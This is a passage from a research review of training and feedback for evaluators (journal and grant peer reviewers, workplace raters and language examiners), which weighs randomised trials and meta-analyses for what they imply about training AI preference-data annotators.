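But the trial does not show how much of the gain came from tailoring, because the programme took place after school and so gave lottery winners more teaching than losers. Chicago Policy Review lists it as an open question whether such programmes add to ordinary coursework or could replace it. Muralidharan and colleagues argued in an earlier version of the paper that the programme made good use of both time and money, which would be hard to explain if the children had only received more of the same teaching. A direct test would need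 a third group that spent the same afternoons on the ordinary syllabus for their grade. A fourth group, using the same software without tailoring, would show whether the benefit came from matching lessons to each child's level or from the software's general quality.

### Why current skill works better than a trait

Connor's program, Mindspark and the equation tutorials all measure what a learner can currently do in the subject they teach, so it is easy to choose a lesson from the results. For example, if a child cannot blend sounds into words, the teacher should teach blending. Nobody in Project MATCH could choose a treatment so directly from a patient's anger score.

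Sigmund Tobias, an educational psychologist who reviewed the field in the 1970s and 1980s, noticed that interactions with prior achievement were more consistent than those with other aptitudes. Kalyuga attributes the failures partly to psychologists borrowing tests designed for selection, which rank people, and using them for diagnosis, which requires finding out what each person is missing.

An annotator's overall accuracy can be used to select them for training, but it doesn't show which kinds of errors they make. Two annotators might each agree with the experts on 70% of comparisons, with one making mistakes because they are fooled by long answers and the other because they don't check calculations. Training targeted by overall accuracy would give both the same course. A diagnostic test would separately score pairs in which the longer answer is worse and pairs in which the more fluent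 answer contains a calculation error.

Scoring each type of error separately makes the scores less reliable, because each rests on fewer questions. Suppose a 60-question test of overall accuracy has a reliability of 0.8. If a developer divides it into six sets of ten questions, one for each type of error, the standard formula gives each set a reliability of only 0.4, assuming that the questions are equally good. With scores that unreliable, the developer would assign many people lessons on faults they don't have. The developer would need to use a much longer test or concentrate on one or two faults that are common and serious.

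Repeating the test helps with this, but how much depends on how the developer uses the results. If each test misjudges a quarter of the annotators and the developer uses only the latest result, about a quarter of them will be in the wrong lesson at any given time. They won't be the same people each time, so nobody is stuck there for long. To reduce the number of mistakes as well, the developer has to combine results. Going by the majority of the last three tests cuts the error rate from 25% to about 16%, provided that the mistakes are independent and people's skills haven't changed much between tests. If people are improving quickly, the older results are out of date, and using only the latest one may be better.

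## Training and feedback for journal and grant reviewers

Most evaluators do work that is much harder to mark than answers in an equations tutorial, which are either right or wrong and can be marked at once. Peer review is the best-studied example of such work. When a researcher submits a paper to a journal, an editor sends it to other researchers in the field, who report on its faults and advise whether to publish it. Most reviewers are volunteers, and the quality of their reports varies a great deal. Journals have tried much the same remedies that a developer might try with annotators, and have tested several in randomised trials.

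Many of those trials took place at *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, whose editors rate every review from 1 to 5, where 3 is satisfactory and 5 is hard to improve. The journal stops using people who regularly score 1 or 2, so the weak reviewers in its trials were the weakest of those it had kept.

### Feedback for the lowest-rated reviewers

*Effect of written feedback by editors on quality of reviews* (Callaham, Knopp and Gallagher, 2002) reports two trials at the journal. In the first, some reviewers with a median rating of 3 or lower were randomly assigned to receive brief written feedback from editors on their reviews. The controls received only the other reviewers' reports and the editor's decision letter. In the second trial, the cutoff was 4 and the feedback was longer and more supportive.

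| | First trial | Second trial |
|---|---|---|
| Median rating of reviewers selected | 3 or lower | 4 or lower |
| Reviewers randomised | 51 | 127 |
| Reviewers with enough data to analyse | 35 | 95 |
| Change in rating, controls (95% interval) | +0.16 (−0.26 to 0.58) | +0.12 (−0.20 to 0.26) |
| Change in rating, feedback (95% interval) | −0.13 (−0.49 to 0.23) | +0.06 (−0.19 to 0.31) |
| Difference the trial had an 80% chance of detecting, as designed | 1 point | 0.5 points |

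(The second trial's interval for controls is not centred on 0.12, so one of those figures is probably a misprint.)

In the first trial, the weak reviewers who got feedback ended up 0.29 points behind the controls (rough 95% interval −0.84 to +0.26, from combining the two intervals). The controls improved a little without feedback, possibly through regression to the mean. In the second trial, the feedback group finished 0.06 points behind, with an interval of roughly −0.4 to +0.3.

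Both trials could have missed useful effects. The first was designed to detect a one-point improvement, the difference between a satisfactory review and a superior one, which is a lot to expect from a few written comments. With only 35 reviewers, it would have missed a half-point benefit more than half the time. The second would have missed a quarter-point benefit about two times in three. But the feedback groups scored slightly lower in both trials, so a benefit of more than about 0.3 points is hard to reconcile with either result.

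The two trials are evidence that this sort of feedback does little for weak reviewers. Comparing the trials can't show whether weak reviewers gain more or less than strong ones from the same help, because Callaham and colleagues also changed the feedback between them, and the second cutoff probably included most of the pool. The typical reviewer in a later sample averaged 3.7.

### Why a CV does not identify weak reviewers

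A journal that doesn't rate its reviewers may struggle to identify the weak ones from their qualifications. Callaham and Tercier (2007), in *The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers*, studied 306 reviewers for one journal, who had written 2,856 reviews over four years. Neither academic rank, experience leading a research grant, nor formal training in statistics or critical appraisal (judging whether a study supports its conclusions) predicted the quality of a reviewer's work.

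A few reviewer characteristics were somewhat associated with better reviews, including working in a university-run hospital and having finished training less than ten years earlier. But given one acceptable review and one unacceptable one, a model that used everything in the survey would have identified the acceptable one only about 52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Callaham and Tercier concluded that skill in reviewing may be "as ill defined and hard to impart" as common sense.

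They also describe a more encouraging earlier study by Evans. Reviewers who were under 40, worked at a top institution, were known personally to the editor and did not know who had written the paper had an 87% chance of producing a good review. Reviewers with none of these advantages had a 7% chance. But only 4% of reviewers had all four, and one of these, not knowing who had written the paper, depends on the review procedure rather than the reviewer.

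The result for formal training is weaker evidence against training than it looks. Reviewers were not randomly assigned to statistics courses, so those who took them may have differed from the rest in other ways. The survey also covered only reviewers the journal had kept, and editors judged just 7% of their reviews unsatisfactory. Qualifications might have looked more useful among a wider range of reviewers.

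The practical lesson for a developer is to find weak annotators by scoring their work, and to keep scoring it. In *Training and Experience of Peer Reviewers* (2007), a reply to a reader's letter, Callaham reported that good reviewers on average stay good for many years, but that a modest proportion get worse. Some had been reliable for years before their ratings fell so far that the journal had to retire them.

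### Workshops, self-teaching and mentors

*The BMJ*, a general medical journal, ran the largest trial of reviewer training. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, randomly assigned the journal's reviewers to a workshop, a self-teaching package or no training. Both kinds of training covered what editors want from a review and how to appraise a randomised trial. The researchers sent each reviewer three manuscripts, four to six months apart, in which they had planted major errors.

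On the first manuscript after training, the two trained groups found an average of 3.14 and 2.96 errors, compared with 2.13 for the controls. The self-taught group's reviews were also rated 0.29 points higher on a five-point quality scale, with an interval from 0.14 to 0.44. Schroter and colleagues thought this difference was too small to matter to an editor. Six months after the training, they no longer found evidence of a benefit.

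Spotting errors is the part of reviewing most like checking an AI's answer, and the effect of training on it may have lasted better than the original report suggests. Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?*, a 2023 review of ten trials, cites one trial with 418 reviewers in which trained reviewers found 3.25 of nine errors and untrained reviewers found 2.7. The interval for the difference runs from 0.2 to 0.9, and even the trained reviewers missed nearly two thirds of the errors. An earlier meta-analysis, Bruce, Chauvin and colleagues (2016), *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, gives 418 as the number of reports on the last manuscript in the *BMJ* trial, so these are apparently the six-month results, which would mean that an improvement of about half an error lasted that long.

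Training also made reviewers more likely to recommend rejection. In the two trained groups, 92% and 84% did so, against 76% of the controls. The researchers had put serious errors in the manuscripts, so the trained reviewers may have been right to reject more of them, but they may also have just become harsher. The researchers would have needed to include some sound manuscripts to distinguish better judgment from greater harshness. This distinction matters for annotators who score each answer, but much less for those who choose between two answers, because being equally harsh on both doesn't change which one they pick.

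Mentoring, a more personal approach, did no better at *Annals*. Houry, Green and Callaham (2012), in *Does mentoring new peer reviewers improve review quality?*, followed every reviewer who joined the journal over four years. They randomly assigned some newcomers mentors from the top 5% of the journal's reviewers. Mentor and newcomer both reviewed each of the newcomer's first three manuscripts and were supposed to discuss them by email or telephone. Four newcomers assigned a mentor never made contact, and the main analysis compared the other 24 with 22 controls.

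Mentored reviewers scored 0.1 points higher on average, with an interval from −0.4 to 0.6. Ratings fell over time in both groups, somewhat faster among mentored reviewers. Houry and colleagues argued that the interval was narrow enough to make a missed benefit unlikely, but it includes improvements larger than the 0.4 points that *BMJ* researchers have treated as important to editors. The trial is therefore stronger evidence against a very large benefit than against a smaller one that would still be useful.

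Houry and colleagues offered a convincing reason why such schemes fail. Learning to analyse a paper and write about it takes detailed, prompt feedback and a chance to try again soon. Most journals send a little feedback long after the reviewer has finished thinking about the paper. In this trial, the pairs were in contact only 2.6 times on average over three reviews, and nobody checked what they discussed.

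Bruce and colleagues pooled five comparisons of training with normal practice, covering 616 reviewers, and found no effect on the quality of reviews. Four of the five came from *Annals*, and many reviewers dropped out. One of the *Annals* trials randomised 150 reviewers but had usable data for only 22. The results also varied more than chance would explain, as expected when the training ranged from receiving a copy of one's ratings to attending a workshop.

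Cochrane pooled five trials that measured changes in editors' ratings and estimated an effect of −0.15 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.39 to 0.10. Taken at face value, that interval rules out all but a tiny average benefit. But Cochrane had little confidence in the estimate because most of the trials were small and poorly reported, and editors' ratings may not be a valid measure of quality.

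Bringing in a specialist looked more promising than training existing reviewers. Bruce and colleagues report that in two trials at the Spanish journal *Medicina Clínica*, adding a statistical reviewer improved the finished manuscripts by 0.58 standard deviations. This effect size can't be compared with those from the training trials, which measured the quality of the reviews rather than the papers. But an editor whose reviewers are weak in statistics can get a better paper by bringing in someone who knows the subject, without having to train the others.

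### Showing grant reviewers how their scores compare

Research funders also rely on reviewers, but their complaint is a different one: two reviewers often give the same proposal very different scores. One cause is that some reviewers score more generously than others. An obvious remedy is to show reviewers how their scores compare with everyone else's, which is a form of tailored training because each reviewer gets different information.

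Hesselberg, Fostervold and colleagues (2021), in *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review*, tested feedback for grant reviewers at the Norwegian Foundation Dam, which funds health projects. They randomised 42 reviewers, without selecting the weak ones. Nineteen received two individual reports comparing their scores and decisions with those of the whole committee. The first came just before the 2018 reviews began, and the second came ten days before the deadline, when they had finished 70% of their reviews on average and could still change them. The other 23 received one general report, which gave the number of proposals and the spread of the committee's scores the year before.

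The researchers measured agreement between pairs of reviewers from the same group who had read the same proposal.

| | General report, 2017 | General report, 2018 | Individual reports, 2017 | Individual reports, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs that agreed on whether the proposal was eligible | 86% | 93% | 83% | 84% |
| Average gap between scores (ten-point scale) | 2.0 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 1.9 |

Agreement on eligibility improved only in the group that got the general report, which did not cover eligibility. Hesselberg and colleagues had no explanation and suspected the result was due to chance. The two groups also reviewed different proposals, so one group may have had more clear-cut cases in 2018.

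The gap between scores narrowed in both groups, by an estimated 0.17 points more with individual reports (interval −0.05 to 0.42). The trial does not rule out a modest effect, since a benefit of 0.4 points is within that interval and would have closed about a fifth of the original gap. The researchers included everyone they could and did not calculate beforehand how large an effect they could detect. They also had no group without feedback, and the general report may have helped too, since its recipients could compare their own scores with the spread of the committee's scores.

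Even accurate reports of this kind might achieve little. Suppose one reviewer scores three proposals 9, 7 and 5, and another scores them 7, 5 and 3. The first is two points more generous throughout, and learning this from a report could bring them into complete agreement. Now suppose one scores the proposals 8, 6 and 4, and the other scores them 4, 6 and 8. They disagree completely about which proposal is best, but the reports would show no problem because their scores have the same average and spread. To resolve the disagreement, they would have to discuss what makes a good proposal. Hesselberg and colleagues similarly thought that reviewers probably needed guidance on interpreting and weighing the criteria.

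A report on how generous an annotator is becomes even less useful when annotators choose the better of two answers, because a generous annotator and a strict one can make all the same choices. Agreement is also only a proxy for quality. If most of a committee shares a systematic error, feedback that pulls everyone towards the average will increase agreement by making the members who were right less accurate.

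Training gave a better result on a task with known answers. In *Grant Peer Review*, Sattler, McKnight and colleagues (2015) showed public health professors a short video on how to use the US National Institutes of Health scoring scale, then asked them to score brief descriptions written to match particular points on the scale. The video improved accuracy and agreement among both novice and experienced reviewers. But the professors did not review any real proposals, so they may have learned what each score means without getting better at judging which score a proposal deserves.

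Recio-Saucedo, Crane and colleagues (2022), in *What works for peer review and decision-making in research funding*, drew on the *BMJ* trial and Sattler's to conclude that training makes reviewing significantly more reliable. This is a fair conclusion for the skills the two trials tested soon after training, which were finding planted errors and applying a defined scale, but the evidence does not extend to overall judgement. Annotator guidelines cover many similar skills, and a short video may be enough to teach them.

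### Eighteen weeks with real manuscripts

All of these courses and reports were short, so perhaps reviewers needed more training and feedback. Peerspectives, a much longer course for doctoral students in Berlin, has 12 hours of lectures followed by 12 hours of workshops. In the workshops, groups of four or five students review papers that *The BMJ* is considering. An experienced editor guides each group and sends its finished report to the journal. The students therefore get detailed feedback while they are still working on the review and another attempt soon afterwards, both of which Houry and colleagues thought were missing.

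*Effectiveness of the researcher-led “Peerspectives” peer review training course on review quality* (Rohmann, Wülk and colleagues, 2026) compared reviews that 78 students wrote alone before and after the course. Two *BMJ* editors scored each review from 1 to 5 without knowing when it was written. The average score rose from 3.47 to 3.83, with 46 students improving, 18 staying the same and 14 getting worse. The researchers describe the gain as editorially significant, although the average rise of 0.36 is just below the 0.4-point threshold they cite. The median rose by 0.5, which is above the threshold.

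The study had no control group. A before-and-after comparison measures

change in score = effect of the course + change that would have happened anyway + any difference between the two tests

and only the first of these is what a developer would want to know. Rohmann and colleagues dealt with the last part well, by having groups of students review different manuscripts in a random order and by hiding the dates from the editors. They could not measure the middle part. Over four and a half months, a doctoral student takes other courses, reads papers and perhaps writes one. Writing the first review is also practice for the second.

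The researchers argue that this natural improvement was negligible, because before the course, older students and those who had done more reviews scored hardly any better than the rest. But that comparison is between different people at one moment, so it is weak evidence of how much one student learns in a semester. In the two feedback trials at *Annals*, the controls improved by 0.16 and 0.12 points. Those were experienced reviewers, some chosen for low scores, so the figures do not apply directly to students. If the students would have improved by that much anyway, the course added a little over 0.2 points.

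Regression to the mean is less of a concern here, because nobody chose the students for low scores. The university could get a much clearer answer by randomly choosing which applicants start this semester and which start next, and having both groups write reviews at the same two times. Another review six months later would show whether the gains fade, as most of them did at *The BMJ*.

The study also provides some evidence on whether weaker evaluators gain more. Students who had never reviewed a paper improved by 0.43 points and those with some experience by 0.22, and the two groups finished almost level. The 0.21-point difference between these gains has a standard error of about 0.18, so it could easily be due to chance and is only weak support for targeted training. The novices had also started only 0.16 points behind, so they were inexperienced rather than notably weak.

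After the course, the students still did not match the journal's own reviewers. The same editors rated both groups on the same manuscripts and gave the top score to 30% of the journal's reviewers and 6% of the students. The journal had chosen many of its reviewers because their earlier reviews were good. As with the superforecasters, selection produced a better group than training did, although the study was not designed to compare the two methods.

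### Comments before the review is final

AI conferences face the journals' problem more urgently, because submissions have grown much faster than the supply of good reviewers. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) received 11,603 papers for 2025, 61% more than the year before. Its organisers tried correcting reviews instead of training reviewers. Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues built an AI system that read each new review alongside the paper and sent the reviewer private comments, which the reviewer could ignore (*Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, 2025).

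The researchers chose reviews at random, regardless of how good the reviewer was. They randomly divided the papers into three equal groups, in which all, half or none of the reviews would go to the system. The system checked these reviews for vague or unsupported criticism, questions that the paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks. If a reviewer complained that a paper was badly written, for example, the system would prompt the reviewer to specify which sentences were hard to follow.

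Two language models separately drafted comments on the review, a third merged the drafts, a fourth removed anything inaccurate or petty, and a fifth put the rest into a standard format. The researchers also ran automatic checks on the result, and the system sent nothing if the result failed twice. The comments arrived about an hour after the reviewer submitted the review, and each review cost around 50 cents to process.

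Of the 22,467 reviews selected, the system classified 12% as good enough to need no comments, and another 4% got none because of failed checks. The remaining 18,946 received three or four comments on average. The system therefore targeted reviews with faults, and since most reviews had at least one, most reviewers received comments.

Among reviewers who received comments, 26.6% revised their reviews, compared with 9.4% of the controls. This comparison slightly overstates the system's effect, because it leaves out the selected reviews that needed no comments but keeps similar reviews in the control group. At least 22.4% of all selected reviews were revised, so the effect was still at least 13 percentage points. In a trial of this size, a difference that large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

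It is less clear how much the reviews improved. Two AI researchers compared 100 reviews before and after revision, without knowing which version was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. But Thakkar and colleagues picked those 100 from reviewers who had acted on more than 60% of the comments. The result shows that reviewers who took the advice usually improved their reviews, but it does not cover the three quarters who made no changes. The study also did not compare these revisions with those that controls made unprompted.

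The judges may also have favoured longer reviews. Reviewers who revised after receiving comments added 80 words on average, and Thakkar and colleagues themselves cite research showing that people who evaluate reviews are biased towards longer ones. Developers face the same bias when annotators compare AI answers.

The fairer comparisons, which include everyone in the lottery, show small effects. Being selected for feedback made reviews 14 words longer on average. Authors' replies were 6% longer and reviewers' responses to them 5.5% longer, which the researchers take as a sign of more engaged discussion. Papers with selected reviews were accepted slightly more often (32.3% against 30.8%), but the difference was not significant.

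None of these measures shows whether reviewers became more accurate. The system rarely commented on misunderstandings, because the researchers had told it to do so only when it was certain and could quote the paper under review. Nearly all its comments were requests for more detail. In one of the few corrections that the study describes, a reviewer had asked how a method performed on Llama, a family of language models, and the system pointed to a table that already gave the answer. The reviewer then asked about a newer version of Llama and a particular dataset. The new question was better, but it also suggests that a reviewer whose objection has been answered may look for another.

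The researchers used a model from mid-2024, and current models are far more capable. A new version could probably identify many more real misunderstandings. That would be a more relevant test for AI feedback, because explaining a wrong choice clearly doesn't help the reward model.

### Correcting a review or training its writer

Training is supposed to improve all of a person's later work, but the ICLR trial measured only whether corrections improved the review being corrected. In one of its published examples, a reviewer pasted the system's two suggested questions into the review word for word. This made the review more useful to the authors, but the reviewer may have learned nothing. The researchers could have tested for learning by comparing the first drafts of people's later reviews, but they kept no record of who the reviewers were, to protect their privacy.

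The choice between training reviewers and correcting each review as it arrives depends on how much work each person does before the training wears off. The *Annals* reviewers in Callaham and Tercier's survey wrote 9.4 reviews each in four years, or about one every five months. If training fades in six months, as most of the benefit did at *The BMJ*, it improves roughly one review per person. At that rate, hardly any course is worth the effort, and correcting each review makes far more sense.

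Training could be more worthwhile for annotators than for reviewers. Someone who compares 50 pairs of answers a day will produce more than 6,000 labels in six months, so even a small, temporary improvement could be worth many times the cost of a day's training. Correction, however, looks more expensive relative to the work being checked. The trial's price of fifty cents is trivial next to the hours a researcher spends on a review, but it equals the cost of two minutes of an annotator's time at $15 an hour, so checking every two-minute label would double the cost of the data. AI systems have become cheaper to run for a given level of ability, but a developer might still want to check only a sample or only the labels most likely to be wrong.

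Timing matters, but the peer-review trials suggest it isn't enough on its own. The Norwegian reviewers received their second report while they could still change their scores, but they did not clearly benefit. The report showed that their scores were unusual, but not which were wrong or why. The ICLR reviewers received prompt, specific comments that quoted a sentence from their review and explained what it lacked, but most ignored them. Those who submitted early were more likely to revise, which suggests that the most organised reviewers used the help most. If the same happens with annotators, optional feedback will help the careless ones least, and a developer who wants to reach them may have to require a response.

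If an AI system tells annotators that they picked the wrong answer and they usually give way, the supposedly human labels will reflect the system's judgement, and any systematic error in it will spread to all the annotators at once. Training carries less of this risk than correcting labels does. To reduce the risk, Thakkar and colleagues withheld the reviewers' scores from the system and told it to improve the points a reviewer had already made, without suggesting new ones. The equivalent for annotators would be a comment such as "you have not checked the calculation in the second answer", which leaves the choice of answer to the annotator.

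A developer could also use corrections to decide what to teach. Comments on hundreds of ordinary labels would reveal each person's recurring faults, such as overlooking calculations or being swayed by long answers, much more reliably than a single test would. Each person could then get a lesson on their own recurring fault. None of the peer-review trials tested this. The Norwegian trial came closest, tailoring its reports to how each person had scored, but the reports didn't cover how they had reasoned.

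## Training examiners and workplace raters

Companies and examination boards also depend on people's judgement, and they have found that frame-of-reference training works better than most of what the journals tried. Raters score sample performances and compare their scores with agreed ones, so that everyone learns the same standard. The psychologists Bernardin and Buckley proposed the idea in 1981 as targeted training, in which organisations would identify raters with unusual standards and teach them the organisation's own. Later researchers mostly gave the training to everyone.

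### What happens in a session

Stamoulis (1990), in *The Effects of Frame-of-Reference and Rater Error Training*, followed Bernardin and Buckley's plan with students who watched videotaped job interviews and rated the interviewer. They scored six aspects of the interviewer's work, such as building rapport and asking relevant questions, from 1 to 7. The session took about an hour and a half:

1. The trainer explained that any job has several sides and that raters need to watch closely.
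2. The group discussed what an interviewer does and went through the six scales.
3. The group listed examples of good and bad behaviour for each scale.
4. The students watched clips of good, average and poor interviewing. The trainer gave the correct score for each and pointed out the behaviour that earned it.
5. The students rated three new clips on their own and wrote down their reasons.
6. The trainer put everybody's scores on the board next to the correct ones and asked each student to explain theirs. The group discussed the reasons, and the trainer explained any gaps.
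7. The trainer summed up.

A developer could run much the same session with pairs of AI answers, showing annotators which answer the experts preferred and why before asking them to judge new pairs.

The later steps of the course, practice and feedback, may matter more than the earlier teaching about standards. *Rater training* (2017) reports an experiment that tested these parts separately. Practice made raters more accurate, and feedback on the practice increased the benefit. Teaching about standards made raters agree with each other more, but it did not make them more accurate than a control group.

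### How much accuracy improves

*Rater training for performance appraisal* (Woehr and Huffcutt, 1994) pooled the early experiments, and *Rater training revisited* (Roch, Woehr and colleagues, 2012) pooled more than four times as many studies. Training improved accuracy by 0.83 standard deviations in the first analysis and 0.50 in the second, according to *Does effectiveness in performance appraisal improve with rater training?* (Rosales Sánchez, Díaz-Cabrera and Hernández-Fernaud, 2019). An improvement of 0.50 makes the average trained rater more accurate than about 69% of untrained ones, which is a large gain from an hour or two of teaching, even if the first estimate was too high.

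Much of this evidence comes from laboratories. Five of the six early experiments that Stamoulis reviewed used undergraduates, and the typical course lasted 30 to 90 minutes. Results with professional examiners are more mixed. *Examiner training and calibration for simulated clinical examinations* (Thampy, Callanan and colleagues, 2026) covers 20 studies of examiners who watch medical and other health students perform clinical tasks. Some studies found modest gains in accuracy or agreement, while others found little change or found that examiners had only become stricter.

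Two randomised trials of rater training had different results. Watari, Ohtsuka and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of online frame-of-reference training on assessment accuracy*, randomised 36 physical therapists who had never examined students. Half took two 90-minute online sessions, while the rest studied the scoring guide by themselves. The trained group agreed better with the correct scores straight after the course and again at follow-up, though the trial lasted only a month. Maniar, in *The effect of rater training on the reliability and validity*, randomised 47 surgeons who were assessing trainees' stitches and knots, and found that training had no significant effect.

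Thampy and colleagues found that when training helped clinical examiners, the benefit was clearest for borderline performances. The same is probably true of AI answers. Almost anyone can choose between a good answer and a terrible one, so a course for annotators should spend most of its time on answers that are close in quality.

### Which improvements matter when choosing between two answers

Cronbach showed in 1955 that a rater's inaccuracy, the gap between their scores and the correct ones, can be split into four parts. Stamoulis measured all four. The table compares students who had frame-of-reference training with a comparison group that practised on the same clips without learning the correct scores. Lower numbers mean smaller errors.

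| Kind of error | Trained | Comparison | Can it change which of two answers wins? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring everything too high or too low | 0.57 | 0.63 | No |
| Scoring one criterion too high or too low for everybody | 0.46 | 0.63 | No |
| Scoring one person too high or too low compared with others | 0.45 | 0.63 | Yes |
| Misjudging a person's particular strengths and weaknesses | 0.50 | 0.56 | Only if some criteria count for more than others |

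The last column applies Cronbach's division to annotators. An annotator who is equally harsh on both answers, even if only about clarity, still prefers the same one. But overrating one answer relative to the other can lead an annotator to pick the wrong one, and this kind of error was significantly smaller in the trained group. Roch and colleagues' results are also encouraging, because one of the measures that improved most was the correlation between a rater's scores and the correct scores. That correlation depends on whether the rater gives higher scores to the people who deserve them, regardless of how strict the rater is.

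### Why warnings about errors can backfire

Before frame-of-reference training was developed, most courses taught raters to avoid common errors. One is leniency, or scoring everybody too high. Another is the halo effect, in which a general impression of a person affects their score on every criterion. This approach, called rater-error training, explains the errors and shows raters what they look like in a set of scores.

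Such courses usually change the scores as intended. But in a 1980 experiment by Bernardin and Pence, raters who took one were less accurate than untrained raters. Pulakos (1983), in *A Comparison of Two Rater Training Programs*, randomly assigned 108 people to error training, accuracy training, both or neither. Error training reduced halo but didn't improve accuracy. Accuracy training improved accuracy, but people who took both courses were less accurate than those who took accuracy training alone.

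Scores that look like rating errors can be accurate. Some employees are good at everything, and a company that dismisses its worst staff has mostly good ones. A rater who has learned to spread scores out and lower them will rate such employees less accurately. In Stamoulis's experiment, error training gave the best results on the overall level of scores, which had been too high, but the worst on two of the other three measures.

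Annotators could react in the same way to a warning about long answers. Suppose the longer answer is better in 60 of 100 pairs. Before the warning, an annotator picks the longer answer in 54 of those 60 pairs and in 16 of the other 40, so 78 labels are correct and the longer answer is chosen 70 times. After the warning, the annotator picks it in 42 of the 60 and 8 of the 40. The longer answer is now chosen exactly half the time, which looks fair, but only 74 labels are correct. A safer lesson would include both long answers that are better and long answers that are worse, with the reasons for each.

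Rosales Sánchez and colleagues found that students who took a course combining error training with three other kinds rated an employee's work closer to the experts' scores than any other group did. But each group had fewer than 20 students, and the researchers formed the groups partly around students' timetables. Warnings may do no harm when a course also teaches the right answers, but Pulakos's larger, randomised experiment suggests that they can.

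### Do raters with unusual standards gain more?

In their original plan, Bernardin and Buckley assumed an aptitude-treatment interaction, in which training would improve raters with unusual standards but teach nothing new to those who already share the organisation's standards. Stamoulis described the experiment as the first direct test of this assumption.

Stamoulis identified the two kinds of rater by giving 309 students a 100-item questionnaire on what interviewers are like. Students whose answers were close to the average in both level and pattern were classed as "normative", and those whose answers differed from it in both were classed as "idiosyncratic". Stamoulis then randomly assigned 63 normative and 66 idiosyncratic students to frame-of-reference training, error training or the comparison session.

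Frame-of-reference training helped, but it did not help idiosyncratic students significantly more than other students. The experiment could have missed a real difference by chance, because the frame-of-reference and comparison groups had only 84 people combined. With that sample, the difference in gains between the two kinds of student has a standard error of about 0.44 standard deviations. Even if idiosyncratic students gained a full standard deviation and the others gained nothing, the experiment would have had only about a 63% chance of detecting the difference.

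A more serious problem is that the idiosyncratic students weren't weak raters. Before training, they were as accurate as the normative ones on three measures and slightly more accurate on the fourth. When the comparison group retook the questionnaire about two weeks later, fewer than half were still in their original category, and chance alone would have put between a quarter and a third there. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether weak raters gain more from training, but it is a good reason to be wary of using an indirect test to choose people for training. Weak raters may also be scarce. When other researchers applied similar criteria to 23 experienced police supervisors, they classed only two as idiosyncratic.

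An older trial with medical examiners is more discouraging for targeted training. Newble and colleagues (1980), whose study Thampy and colleagues include, had 18 examiners score videotaped examinations of patients' legs. Some then had no training, some had half an hour, and some had that plus two hours of group discussion. Two months later, training had not significantly improved agreement. They concluded that consistent examiners didn't need the training and that it didn't work on inconsistent ones, and recommended selecting examiners who were already consistent. But with only about six examiners in each group, they could have missed a substantial benefit.

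Confidence and motivation may matter as well as skill. *Evaluating rater training with double-pretest one-posttest designs* (Moser, Kemter and colleagues, 2016), a study of 45 people from the workforce, found that raters with little confidence in their own ratings improved more than confident ones. *Frame-of-Reference Training Effectiveness* (Dierdorff, Surface and Brown, 2010), a field study, found that people who mainly wanted to avoid looking incompetent tended to do worse in the course, but less so if they were confident in their ability to learn. The two findings are compatible, since someone can doubt their ratings and still expect to learn. They also suggest a risk in targeted training, because telling annotators they are on a course because of their low scores could make them more worried about looking incompetent.

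Moser and colleagues tested people twice before the course and once after it, a design that would be useful to a developer who can't leave anyone untrained. The change between the first two tests shows how much people improve through practice alone. If a developer uses the first test to pick the weak annotators, most of their rebound towards the average also appears by the second test, before any training.

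### Measuring one examiner's habits

Language examiners mark essays and spoken answers by the thousand, which makes it possible to measure each examiner's habits separately. The usual method is many-facet Rasch measurement. For a simple pass-or-fail decision, it assumes that

log(P(pass) / P(fail)) = candidate's ability − difficulty of the task − examiner's severity

Reward models use this same curve. An examiner of average severity (zero) will pass a candidate who is one unit above the difficulty 73% of the time, and an examiner who is one unit more severe will pass the same candidate 50% of the time. On a scale with more than two scores, a similar equation applies to each step from one score to the next. A computer finds the values that best fit all the scores. For this to work, examiners need to mark some of the same work, because otherwise nobody could tell a severe examiner from one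 who had weak candidates.

The model also predicts each score, so researchers can measure an examiner's consistency by how far the actual scores are from the predictions. They divide each squared difference by the variation the model expects, then average the results. An average near 1 is normal. A much higher average means the examiner is erratic, and a much lower one can mean they are playing it safe by giving nearly everybody the same score.

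Bias is a regular departure from an examiner's usual severity. For example, an examiner may be average overall but half a unit too severe on grammar, or with one kind of candidate. *Using Multifacet Rasch Analysis to Examine the Effectiveness of Rater Training* describes a training programme in which a bias analysis showed that several trainees were rating particular crews inconsistently. The trainer could then give them feedback about those crews.

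A useful report for annotators who compare answers would have to cover biases that favour one answer over another, such as giving too much credit for confident wording.

### Individual reports and what they changed

Cushing Weigle (1998), in *Using FACETS to model rater training effects*, compared eight experienced and eight inexperienced examiners before and after ordinary group training. The examiners marked overlapping sets from 60 essays written for an English placement test at UCLA. Before training, the inexperienced examiners were more severe and less consistent than the experienced ones. Afterwards the two groups differed less and most examiners had become more consistent, but examiners still differed significantly in severity.

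This is some of the better evidence that weaker evaluators gain more from the same training. Cushing Weigle grouped the examiners by experience rather than by score, so regression to the mean is a less likely explanation than usual. But the study had no untrained group, so the new examiners might have caught up just by marking essays. With eight people in each group, one or two unusual examiners could also have accounted for much of the difference.

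In 2005, Elder, Knoch and two colleagues in New Zealand gave examiners of a university writing test individual feedback on their marking, and reported positive results. The same team then tried online training, in which eight examiners marked sample essays and immediately saw how far each of their scores was from the official one (Elder, Barkhuizen and colleagues, 2007, *Evaluating rater responses to an online training program for L2 writing assessment*). Agreement improved only a little overall, and some examiners responded to the training much more than others.

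One round of feedback may be too little. Knoch (2011) tested this by repeatedly giving individual reports to examiners of an English test for health professionals over a longer period, but the reports had no clear effect on their marking. Huang and Chen (2022) had better results in *Individualized feedback to raters in language assessment*. Examiners who received feedback twice kept their improvement in severity, and those who received it once kept their improvement in consistency.

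Examiners' severity seems hard to change. Eckes, a language-testing researcher, cites several studies in which examiners still differed in severity after training, and one in which the differences lasted three years. If severity is that stable, an examination board can correct the scores instead of trying to change the examiner, for example by adding half a point to the scores of anyone who is half a point too harsh. Correction doesn't always work either. In *Do you see what I see?* (2026), ten graduate students rated video clips of 15 school pupils. Training reduced the differences between raters for disruptive behaviour but not for engagement in class, and neither training nor statistical correction produced the improvement in scores the researchers had hoped for.

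### Is a shared standard better than individual feedback?

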